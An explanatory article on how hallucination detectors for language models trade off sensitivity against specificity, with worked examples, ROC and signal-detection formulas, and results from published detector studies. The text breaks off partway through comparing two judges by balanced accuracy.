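# Sensitivity and specificity in hallucination detection: does catching more errors mean flagging more correct answers?

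## What does a hallucination detector do, and in what two ways can it be wrong?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent text that is false or has no basis in the documents a user supplied. Researchers call this a hallucination. A hallucination detector is any method that labels a piece of model output as hallucinated or not, or scores how likely it is to be hallucinated. Companies use detectors to decide which answers to show users, and researchers use them to compare models.

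A detector can miss a hallucination, or it can flag a correct answer. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinations it flags, and specificity is the share of correct answers it leaves unflagged. Both depend on what counts as a hallucination.

### Two meanings of the word

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any content that the source document does not support, which is a lack of faithfulness. Once people started asking models questions without supplying a document, the word also came to cover false statements about the world, which lack factual correctness. The last two uses are both current.

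A sentence can be true even if its source doesn't support it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's one-sentence summary and a language model's summary both include the correct year, 2016. Flagging "2016" is correct if the detector is meant to find unsupported details, but it is a false alarm if the detector is meant to find false ones.

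Such cases were uncommon in that study, where over 90% of the details that models added from outside the article were wrong. But the systems were early ones, and those with more general training added true details more often, so unsupported details from current models are probably false less often. A summary can also be faithful but false if it repeats an error in its source. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of detectors and the tests for them, includes this possibility in its definitions.

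### Four families of detector

Sampling methods measure how much a model's answers vary when it receives the same question repeatedly. The best-known score is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They drew ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that two answers belong together if each implies the other. In its simplest version the score is H = −Σ p(C) log p(C), where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. One model, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gave KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. A split of seven to three would score 0.61 (with natural logarithms), while ten answers with the same meaning score 0 and ten with different meanings score 2.30. The method misses any error that the model repeats every time, because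 those answers also score 0. It can also raise false alarms. A model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, and the grouping step treated these as different meanings, which gave a correct answer a high score.

Probes take their input from inside a language model, which computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that give every token such a probability as the model writes, to catch invented names, dates and citations. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) covers probes that run before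 the answer exists, using the hidden states for the question alone. A probe can also use hidden states from a model that didn't write the answer. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, passed the source text, the question and the finished answer through a second model and probed that one, so a single probe could score the output of six different generators.

A trained entailment checker takes a document and a claim and scores whether the claim follows from the document. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small checker with 770 million parameters, trained on about 35,000 examples. For some of the examples, GPT-4 wrote a document that supports a claim only if the reader combines two sentences, then a second version that omitted one of those sentences. The checker's score runs from unsupported to supported, with a default cut-off of 0.5. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics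 for Trustworthy AI* lists a similar model, HHEM, for which a score of 0 indicates hallucination and 1 indicates consistency. Entailment checkers test only faithfulness, so a perfect one given the Goldsmith article would mark "2016" as unsupported.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to give a verdict on another model's output. Some judges receive evidence, as in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), where the prompts supply a question, a reference text and an answer, and ask for the single word "True" if the answer is hallucinated. The "blind" judge in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) receives only the question and the answer, and returns a probability from 0 to 1. Its prompt lists warning signs, including suspiciously specific details, which a correct and precise answer may also contain. A judge without evidence depends on what it has learned, and *DECK* (2026)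 points out that it will miss a confident fabrication on a subject where it has the same knowledge gap as the model that wrote the answer.

A detector's inputs limit the kinds of hallucination it can find. Repeated sampling and blind judges don't use a source document, so they can assess only factual correctness, and Belikova and Rykov caution that agreement among samples is only an indirect sign of correctness. Probes can assess either factual correctness or faithfulness to a source, depending on the labels used to train them.

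### From a score to a flag

Most of these methods return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags an answer. Many tools score confidence instead of suspicion, so they predict a hallucination when the score falls below the threshold, as Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) do in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, gives the example of a threshold of 0.6 on a score for how well the source supports a response. The service blocks any response that scores lower, which is the same as flagging everything above 0.4 on a scale of suspicion.

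Once the threshold is fixed, every answer falls into one of four cells. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, careful checking shows that 100 are hallucinated, by whichever definition the checkers chose. A detector flags 170.

| | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 caught errors (true positives) | 90 false alarms (false positives) | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 missed errors (false negatives) | 810 answers rightly left alone (true negatives) | 830 |
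| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five standard measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | In this set |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all outputs that are hallucinated | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of non-hallucinated outputs that it leaves unflagged | 810 / 900 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of non-hallucinated outputs that it flags | 90 / 900 = 10% |
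| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that are hallucinated | 80 / 170 = 47% |

The false positive rate is one minus specificity. A rate of 10% means that the detector flags one correct answer in ten, not that 10% of its flags are wrong. In this set, 90 of the 170 flags are wrong, or 53%. Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the first table, while precision uses both columns and therefore changes with prevalence.

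Publications use different names for these measures. Sensitivity is also called recall or true positive rate, and Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) call it detection power in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*. Publications also differ in which class they count as positive, and this causes more trouble. Here "positive" always means "hallucinated", just as a positive medical test means disease. *MiniCheck* uses the label 1 for a supported claim. If supported claims were the positive class, the share of them that a checker accepts would be called sensitivity, although it is specificity in the terms used here.

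A detector's error rates also depend on the unit being counted, which may be a whole response, a sentence, a single claim or a name. *MiniCheck* cites a set of model-written biographies, 110 to 150 words long, that each contain 26 to 41 separate facts. A checker that wrongly flags 10% of correct facts has a specificity of 90% on single facts, but it will raise an average of three false alarms in a biography with 30 facts, all correct. If we count by response, most such biographies will be wrongly flagged.

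### Why neither figure means much alone

A detector can reach 100% sensitivity without being able to tell hallucinations from correct answers. If it flags all 1,000 answers, it catches all 100 hallucinations. It also flags all 900 correct answers, so its specificity is 0% and its precision is 10%, the same as the prevalence. A detector that never flags anything has 100% specificity and 0% sensitivity.

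Less extreme figures can be just as uninformative. Suppose a program ignores the text and flags eight answers in ten at random. On average it catches 80 of the 100 hallucinations, as many as the detector in the table. The two differ only on the correct answers, where the random program flags 720 and the detector flags 90. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers classified correctly, can also mislead. The detector in the table classifies 890 of the 1,000 answers correctly, while the one that never raises a flag classifies 900 correctly.

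Real detectors can come close to the silent detector. Rathmayr and colleagues asked a small open model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, whether any part of an answer lacked support in its source. Across 2,700 answers, about a third of them hallucinated, the model seems to have almost never replied "Yes". Such a detector raises hardly any false alarms, so it would look excellent in a report that gave only its specificity.

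A useful report gives both sensitivity and specificity, measured at the same threshold on the same answers. Obeso and colleagues did this for the process that produced their training labels, in which Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to check each name, date or citation. They planted 904 known errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The process caught 729 of them, a sensitivity of 80.6%, and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered items as errors, a specificity of 84.2%. These results are far better than chance, but they mean that the labels used to train the probes include both missed errors and correct items marked as wrong.

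### What each mistake costs

A missed error reaches the reader, who has more reason to trust it because it passed a check. Farquhar and colleagues list invented legal precedents and risks to patients' lives in radiology among the harms of hallucination. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, there may be no reader to notice the error. Belikova and Rykov describe how an agent can pass a false intermediate result to other software, or store it in memory that later steps use, leading to further errors.

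The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does with a flagged answer. Some systems withhold it. AWS, for example, sells a filter that blocks responses whose score is too low, so a false alarm leaves the user without a good answer. Other systems rewrite the flagged answer. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a response gives "SuperWidget v2.1" as the latest product, but the source document lists v2.2, so the software changes the response to match. If the response were correct and the document out of date, the same correction would replace a true statement with a false one.

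A third use of flags is to direct human attention. Bouchard and Chauhan note that many companies produce far more model output than their staff could read, and propose sending only the least trustworthy responses to a reviewer. In the invented set, reviewing the 170 flagged answers at five minutes each would take about 14 hours, including seven and a half spent on correct answers. Checking all 1,000 would take 83 hours. The false alarms are tolerable in this case, provided that the 20 missed errors are too.

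Which error is worse depends on the application. AWS suggests that a customer-facing financial service may want a strict threshold because it can tolerate little inaccurate content, but warns that a stricter threshold blocks more responses.

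## Must a detector that catches more errors also flag more correct answers?

A detector that catches more errors doesn't always flag more correct answers. Lowering an existing detector's threshold catches more hallucinations but nearly always flags more correct answers too. Improving the detector's score, so that hallucinations and correct answers overlap less, can reduce both missed hallucinations and false alarms. A reported rise in sensitivity from 77% to 89% could come from either change.

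### Moving the threshold

Suppose a detector flags every answer with a suspicion score above 0.6, and its owner lowers the threshold to 0.5. The detector still flags every answer it flagged before, and now also flags those that score between 0.5 and 0.6. Any hallucinations in that range raise sensitivity, and any correct answers in it lower specificity. The change adds no false alarms only if no correct answer scores in that range.

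In symbols, with S for the score and t for the threshold:

sensitivity = P(S > t | hallucinated)

false positive rate = P(S > t | not hallucinated)

Sensitivity and the false positive rate both rise or stay level as the threshold t falls. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the detector flags everything. A detector that flags at random will flag correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, so its curve is the diagonal between those corners.

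The slope of the curve at threshold t is f_H(t) / f_C(t), where f_H and f_C are the score densities for hallucinations and correct answers. If a score is twice as common among hallucinations as among correct answers, lowering the threshold slightly past it gains two points of sensitivity for each point of specificity lost. In a useful detector, this ratio falls as the score falls, so each further reduction in the threshold gains less sensitivity per point of specificity lost.

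Suppose a detector's scores for correct answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for hallucinations have the same spread but a mean of 1.5. At a threshold t, specificity is Φ(t) and sensitivity is Φ(1.5 − t), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With the threshold halfway between the means, at 0.75, both equal Φ(0.75), or 77%. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 raises sensitivity to Φ(1.25), or 89%, and cuts specificity to Φ(0.25), or 60%. The detector now catches 12 more of every 100 hallucinations and flags about 17 more of every 100 correct answers. Lowering the threshold by another 0.5 would catch only six or seven more of every 100 hallucinations and flag about 20 more of every 100 correct answers.

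### Separating the scores better

Now suppose a better score moves the means 2.5 standard deviations apart without changing the spreads. At each threshold, specificity is the same as before, because the scores of correct answers haven't changed, but sensitivity is higher.

| Threshold | Specificity | Sensitivity, means 1.5 apart | Sensitivity, means 2.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 89% | 60% | 89% |
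| 0.75 | 77% | 77% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 89% | 99% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 96% | over 99% |

At the new midpoint, 1.25, the better detector has 89% sensitivity and 89% specificity. It catches as many hallucinations as the weaker detector did with its lowered threshold, but it flags 11% of correct answers instead of 40%. If the threshold were instead set to keep specificity at 77%, the better detector would catch 96% of hallucinations.

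Changing the threshold moves a detector along its curve on the graph, while better separation gives it a higher curve. For normal distributions with equal spreads, the whole curve depends only on d′, the distance between the means in standard deviations. The equation is sensitivity = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + d′), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. It comes from signal detection theory, and *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to a different decision, whether a model refuses a request.

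The same theory can work backwards from a pair of measured rates to find which change took place. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies it to models deciding when to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(false positive rate)]

Here c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint, and a negative value means the detector flags readily. In the worked example, lowering the threshold moves c from 0 to −0.5 and leaves d′ at 1.5, while switching to the better detector raises d′ to 2.5 and leaves c at 0. Sensitivity is 89% in both cases, but the false positive rates differ. The detector used on the earlier set of 1,000 answers, with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, has a d′ of about 2.1.

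AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is another summary that doesn't require normal distributions. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two detectors in the example have AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.96.

Real scores can perform almost as well as the weaker of these detectors. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) asked three small models factual questions and scored each answer by the average log-probability the model gave its words. Cacioli counts correct answers as positive, but counting errors as positive instead would not change the separation or the AUROC. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions, the separation was about 1.4 to 1.5, measured with a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads. The spreads were unequal in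 all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Llama's AUROC on the trivia questions was 0.74 to 0.81, lower than the roughly 0.83 to 0.86 that normal distributions with this separation would give, so the worked example makes detection look slightly easier than it was in these data.

Cacioli predicted that changing the temperature would act like moving a threshold. It did shift the threshold, but it also raised AUROC, because the models wrote different answers with more widely spread scores. The answers also got worse, with one model's accuracy on trivia falling from 59% at the lowest temperature to 34% at the highest. A higher AUROC means that errors are easier to pick out, but there may also be more of them.

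Changing the detector itself is a more useful way to separate the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Developers can give it evidence to check against, have an LLM judge reason before its verdict, or fine-tune the detector on labelled examples, which has improved both sensitivity and specificity in some tests. How much they can gain depends on why the scores overlap.

### Why the scores overlap

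Most detectors measure signals that tend to accompany errors, such as variation between answers, low probability or an unusual hidden state, rather than truth itself. These signals also vary with other things, including the subject of the question.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested this with artificial questions that asked for the product of two numbers, the year of a historical event, or the number of times a word appeared in a list. They fed ready-made responses to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and computed scores from its internal state. The "hidden score" measures how widely the hidden states of a response spread out, and the "attention score" measures how strongly each token attends to itself. They varied the severity of the errors by changing how far the wrong numbers were from the right ones.

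Larger errors were easier to detect. From the mildest of three error levels to the most severe, the AUROC of the attention score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 on multiplication, from 0.61 to 0.75 on history and from 0.58 to 0.65 on counting. These figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the model layer that gave the best result. A detector's error rates therefore depend partly on how wrong the wrong answers in a test are. A threshold low enough to catch the mildest errors will also flag many correct answers.

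Mixing the three subjects hurt detection much more. Even for the most severe errors, the AUROC of the attention score fell to 0.60, because typical scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers within a subject, so no single threshold suited all three. The researchers then made six copies of each response, changing its number by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, and measured how many standard deviations the original's score lay from the copies' average. On the mildest errors across all subjects, this raised the AUROC of the hidden score from 0.56 to 0.96. The normalization reduced both missed errors and false alarms by removing a source of overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers. It would be harder to apply to ordinary prose, where a program must locate the claim and generate suitable alternatives.

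A score can also rate correct responses as more suspicious than wrong ones. The hidden score did this with some test responses that were incoherent, repeating the answer with a different number each time. Its AUROC on these was 0.03, so it rated the correct response as more suspicious than the incoherent one in about 97% of pairs. A threshold low enough to catch the incoherent responses would also flag almost every correct one. Matrix entropy, another measure of how spread out the hidden states are, identified the incoherent responses almost perfectly but did worse than chance on responses that stopped too early.

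### Errors that resemble knowledge

Overlap is worst when a model produces true and false answers in the same way. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate this with Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. Because of that association, a model can add "Chicago" to both "Barack Obama studied in the city of", which is correct, and "Barack Obama was born in the city of", which is false. They call the false completion an associated hallucination. If a model knows nothing about a person and supplies a plausible city anyway, they call the result an unassociated hallucination.

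To tell the two apart, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its probabilities for the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the hallucination as associated, because the model had relied heavily on the name. Otherwise they classed it as unassociated. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

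They then trained probes on the last token's hidden state, using one set of correct answers and associated hallucinations and another of correct answers and unassociated hallucinations. For Llama-3-8B, a threshold behaved differently in the two cases.

| Threshold | Unassociated: sensitivity | Unassociated: specificity | Associated: sensitivity | Associated: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 69.7% | 58.3% |
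| 0.3 | 87.9% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 60.1% | 67.9% |
| 0.7 | 86.7% | 94.2% | 53.4% | 72.5% |
| 0.9 | 83.8% | 96.3% | 43.3% | 77.1% |

For unassociated hallucinations, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered sensitivity by six points and raised specificity by 13. For associated hallucinations, the same change lowered sensitivity by 26 points and raised specificity by only 19. The formula above gives a d′ of 2.2 to 2.8 for unassociated hallucinations, about the same as the better detector in the worked example. For associated hallucinations, d′ is only about 0.6 to 0.7, so no threshold gives both high sensitivity and high specificity.

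Detectors other than probes also did poorly on associated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues found that consistency across several Llama-3-8B responses to the same prompt had an AUROC of 0.84 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 on associated ones. The probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.49 on associated hallucinations, no better than chance. These results come from two fairly small models and four kinds of fact, and the boundary between the categories is a cut-off on a continuous measure. But such different signals gave similar results, which suggests that the overlap isn't specific to one detector.

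The mix of errors also changes with how well known the subject is. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama-3-8B's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated hallucinations. Among those with the most views, the figures were 34% and 14%. A test that asks mainly about obscure people will therefore contain mostly errors that are easy to detect, and it will overstate the detector's sensitivity on questions about famous people.

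The same overlap limits attempts to make a model decline questions it would get wrong. After the researchers trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions, using examples of unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

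### Errors that a model repeats

Sampling detectors also miss errors that a model repeats, which *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes as an intrinsic limit. Asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" three times, but the correct answer was football. A detector that measures only disagreement can't flag this error without also flagging every correct answer that the model repeats.

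That example comes from *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026), which measured the size of the blind spot. The study put factual questions from three sets to four models, drew three answers to each, and counted a question as hallucinated if none of the answers contained the correct one. It called errors "Ghost" if at least two of the three answers matched and "Flickering" if all three differed. A disagreement score separated Flickering errors from correct answers well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96. For Ghost errors, AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, which is about chance or worse.

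The researchers point out that the gap, 0.35 to 0.46, is partly a result of their method. They used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them, so the errors sorted as repeated were bound to score low. To get a fairer estimate, they kept the groups fixed and scored the full responses by how much their wording or meaning varied. Repeated errors were still harder to detect for every model and question set, but the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29. These scores still compare several answers to the same question. A stricter test used only signals from generating a single answer, which was possible for two of the models. The gap remained clear for one of them, at 0.09 to 0.12, but was statistically significant on only one question set for the other.

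That stricter test also showed that repeated errors can be detected to some degree, since AUROC for them rose to between 0.60 and 0.79. At a working threshold, though, they were still harder to catch than varying errors. The researchers built a fuller detector for one model, LLaDA, from 36 features and set its threshold to flag at most 30% of correct answers. On one set of trivia questions, it caught 92% of varying errors and 58% of repeated ones. On the other two sets, it caught 85% against 63%, and 94% against 84%. The overall sensitivity on the trivia set was 66%, which doesn't show the gap between the two kinds of error.

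A detector that misses repeated errors loses more overall sensitivity on some models than on others. Repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of hallucinations in three of the models, but only 16% to 30% in the fourth. These shares depend on when two answers count as the same. Under a stricter rule, which required each answer to imply the other, the range for the first three models fell to 20% to 56%.

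A new signal might separate repeated errors from facts. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) propose that many patterns in a model's weights support a well-learned fact, while a memorized error depends on only a few and is more fragile. Their method adds small random noise to the numerical form of the question and measures how much this disturbs the gradient, which describes how the weights would have to change to make the answer more probable. The curvature of the model's training objective around the answer, a direct measure of fragility, was on average 2.5 times as great for stable errors as for facts. They report better detection than with entropy-based methods. The method requires access to the model's weights, so users can't apply it to a commercial model they reach only through a website.

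A test can hide how often a detector misses confident errors if it also counts openly doubtful responses, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe", as hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations and treated such responses separately. The detectors flagged doubtful responses more often than confident errors, and had the most difficulty with errors that persisted however the researchers rephrased the question. Including responses that already warn the reader therefore raises a detector's reported sensitivity above its sensitivity to confident errors.

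### Correct names that look suspicious

Uncertainty scores also fail in the opposite way, by flagging correct words that are hard to predict. This is easiest to see when a detector scores individual words and names. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, which they call entities although they include ordinary words. They marked each unit as hallucinated or not using existing labels from fact-by-fact checks against Wikipedia. About 15% were hallucinated.

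They then tested five uncertainty scores, setting the threshold for each to maximize F1, an average of precision and sensitivity. The false positive rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and sensitivity and the 15% prevalence.

| Score | Sensitivity | Precision | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 74% | 18% | 60% | 0.57 |
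| Entropy | 86% | 17% | 74% | 0.57 |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | 100% | 15% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Shifting Attention to Relevance | 51% | 26% | 26% | 0.67 |
| Focus | 66% | 38% | 19% | 0.78 |

Likelihood flags a word if the model gave it a low probability, and entropy flags a word if the model spread its probability over many possible words. Both caught most of the hallucinated units, but they also flagged well over half of the correct ones. Claim-Conditioned Probability, which is designed to ignore alternatives that wouldn't change the meaning, had 100% sensitivity only because the threshold that gave it the best F1 score flagged nearly everything.

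The last two rows show that a detector can catch more errors without raising more false alarms. Focus caught more hallucinated units than Shifting Attention to Relevance and flagged fewer correct ones on the same text. Shifting Attention to Relevance weights each word by how much the sentence's meaning changes without it. This can give little weight to a repeated place name such as "Santa Cruz", because removing one of its words barely changes the meaning. Focus scores only keywords, adjusts their probabilities for how rare each word is, and raises a word's score when it depends on suspect earlier words.

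Even Focus raised many false alarms on names. One biography correctly listed an actress's films as *A Bronx Tale*, *Just Cause* and *Belly*. *HalluEntity* (2025), the journal version of the study, explains that the films could have come in any order. After "appearing in films such as", the model divided its probability among several reasonable titles, so each one looked uncertain. The score had measured uncertainty about what to mention next rather than about whether it was true.

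A detector that ignored names would miss many errors. In the biographies, 31% of proper nouns were hallucinated, compared with 12% of prepositions and similar words. Lowering the threshold for names would catch more of these errors but also flag more correct names.

Position in the sentence causes a similar mismatch. Only 9% of the first six words of sentences were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. But the likelihood score rated words as most suspect near the start, where many continuations are possible, and less suspect later on. Most of its false alarms therefore came early in the sentence, where errors were rare, and it missed more errors near the end, where they were common. Focus carries high scores forward from earlier words to later ones, so it missed fewer errors near the end but also flagged more correct words there.

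The study may overstate the false alarms because its scores reflect one model's uncertainty about another's words. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but the figures in the table come from running Llama 3 8B on them. Yeh and colleagues repeated the test with 16 other models and found that the choice of score affected the results more than the choice of model did. Using a larger model from the same family usually changed the results by less than 0.01.

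## How can two detectors be compared when each makes both kinds of error?

Two detectors are easy to rank if one catches more hallucinations and flags fewer correct answers. If each is better on one count, the ranking depends on how the comparison weighs missed hallucinations against false alarms. Every single-number measure includes such a weighting, and in some measures it changes with how common hallucinations are. Even two detectors that are equally able to tell hallucinations from correct answers can get different results if one flags answers more readily.

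### Fifteen detectors on the same sentences

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested 15 detectors on VeriGray, a set of model-written summaries. Graduate students checked each sentence against the source document, so a hallucination here is a sentence that the source doesn't support. The figures below exclude sentences whose label depended on outside knowledge or interpretation. The published percentages imply about 300 hallucinated sentences and 1,510 faithful ones, a prevalence of 17%.

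The researchers published sensitivity and balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Specificity is therefore twice the balanced accuracy minus the sensitivity. For GPT-5, that is 2 × 82.5 − 71.0, or 94.0%.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Beaten on both counts by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 99.5% | 60.4% | 34.5% | None |
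| QwQ 32B | 48.0% | 98.2% | 73.1% | 61.3% | None |
| GPT-5 with retrieval | 72.0% | 95.2% | 83.6% | 73.5% | None |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.4% | GPT-5 with retrieval |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.7% | 93.9% | 79.3% | 66.3% | GPT-5, with or without retrieval |
| MiniCheck 7B | 25.7% | 95.9% | 60.8% | 35.1% | QwQ 32B |
| Lynx 70B | 38.7% | 93.5% | 66.1% | 45.1% | QwQ 32B, GPT-5 and others |
| Lynx 8B | 37.0% | 86.4% | 61.7% | 35.9% | Lynx 70B and others |
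| Claim-Conditioned Probability | 48.0% | 69.8% | 58.9% | 31.9% | GPT-5 and others |
| ReDeEP | 66.7% | 47.5% | 57.1% | 30.8% | GPT-5, with or without retrieval |

The first five are general-purpose models acting as LLM judges. Lynx, like MiniCheck, is a model trained to detect unsupported text, and ReDeEP uses signals from inside a language model.

ReDeEP catches three times as many hallucinations as DeepSeek-V3, but it flags more than half of the faithful sentences. GPT-5 catches slightly more hallucinations than ReDeEP and flags only 6% of the faithful sentences, so there is no reason to prefer ReDeEP's setting on this data. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 are harder to rank because GPT-5 catches about 150 more hallucinations but also raises about 85 more false alarms. A user who can tolerate almost no false alarms might choose DeepSeek-V3.

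Some of the wins are narrow. With retrieval, GPT-5 caught about three more hallucinations and raised about 20 fewer false alarms. It also searched the web pages the annotators had collected while labelling, an advantage it wouldn't have in ordinary use. GPT-5 may have had a small advantage even without retrieval, because it was one of five models whose disagreements with the labels led the annotators to recheck them.

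Fine-tuning can make a detector clearly better by reducing both kinds of error. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a test on scientific peer reviews, fine-tuning raised sensitivity and lowered the false positive rate for two models.

### What each single number rewards

Many publications rank detectors by a single number. The table gives the formulas for five common measures. TP is the number of caught errors, FP the number of false alarms, TN the number of correct answers left alone, and FN the number of missed errors. The last two columns apply the formulas to a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, like the one used earlier on 1,000 answers.

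| Measure | Formula | At 10% prevalence | At 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 89% | 85% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 59% | 84% |
| Macro-averaged F1 | ½ [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)] | 76% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ (sensitivity + specificity) | 85% | 85% |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Accuracy, F1 and macro-averaged F1 depend on prevalence, so the same detector can score differently on a test set with a different share of hallucinations. Balanced accuracy and Youden's J stay the same, provided the new test set has the same mix of easy and hard cases.

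Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so the larger class dominates it. QwQ 32B and GPT-5 each make about 180 mistakes on the clear-cut VeriGray sentences, and both are about 90% accurate. But QwQ misses 156 hallucinations, compared with 87 for GPT-5. A detector that never flagged anything would be 83% accurate on the same sentences. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), SAC3 flagged nothing in responses from mental health chatbots and was 86% to 90% accurate.

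F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It ignores correct answers that the detector did not flag, so detectors with very different specificity can have similar F1 scores. DeepSeek-V3 and Lynx 8B have F1 scores of 34.5% and 35.9%, but DeepSeek-V3 raised about seven false alarms and Lynx 8B about 208. Their scores are close because Lynx 8B also caught 47 more hallucinations.

An F1 score should also be compared with the score from flagging everything, which is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the prevalence. On VeriGray that baseline is 28%, and the two versions of LLM-Check, another detector in the study, scored about the same, at 28.0% and 28.6%. At 50% prevalence, the baseline would be 67%.

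Macro-averaged F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with hallucinations as the positive class and one with correct answers. It therefore gives some credit for not flagging correct answers. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) rewrites each class's F1 as twice the number of times the detector applied the label correctly, divided by the number of times it applied the label plus the number of times it should have. The measure therefore favours detectors that flag about as many answers as there are hallucinations, even if users would accept extra false alarms to catch more errors.

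### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that balanced accuracy is the best single measure for choosing an LLM judge. It carries the same information as Youden's J, since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Their argument starts from a particular use, comparing how often different models misbehave. If a model truly misbehaves in a share x of its responses, the judge will report a share

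y = sensitivity × x + false positive rate × (1 − x).

When two models' true hallucination rates differ by Δx, the rates a judge reports for them differ by J × Δx, where J is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. With a J of 0.6, a true gap of ten percentage points appears as six. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the gap, which makes it easier to see which model is worse.

They give the example of two judges looking for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations.

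| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 57% |
| Specificity | 85% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 45% | 47% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

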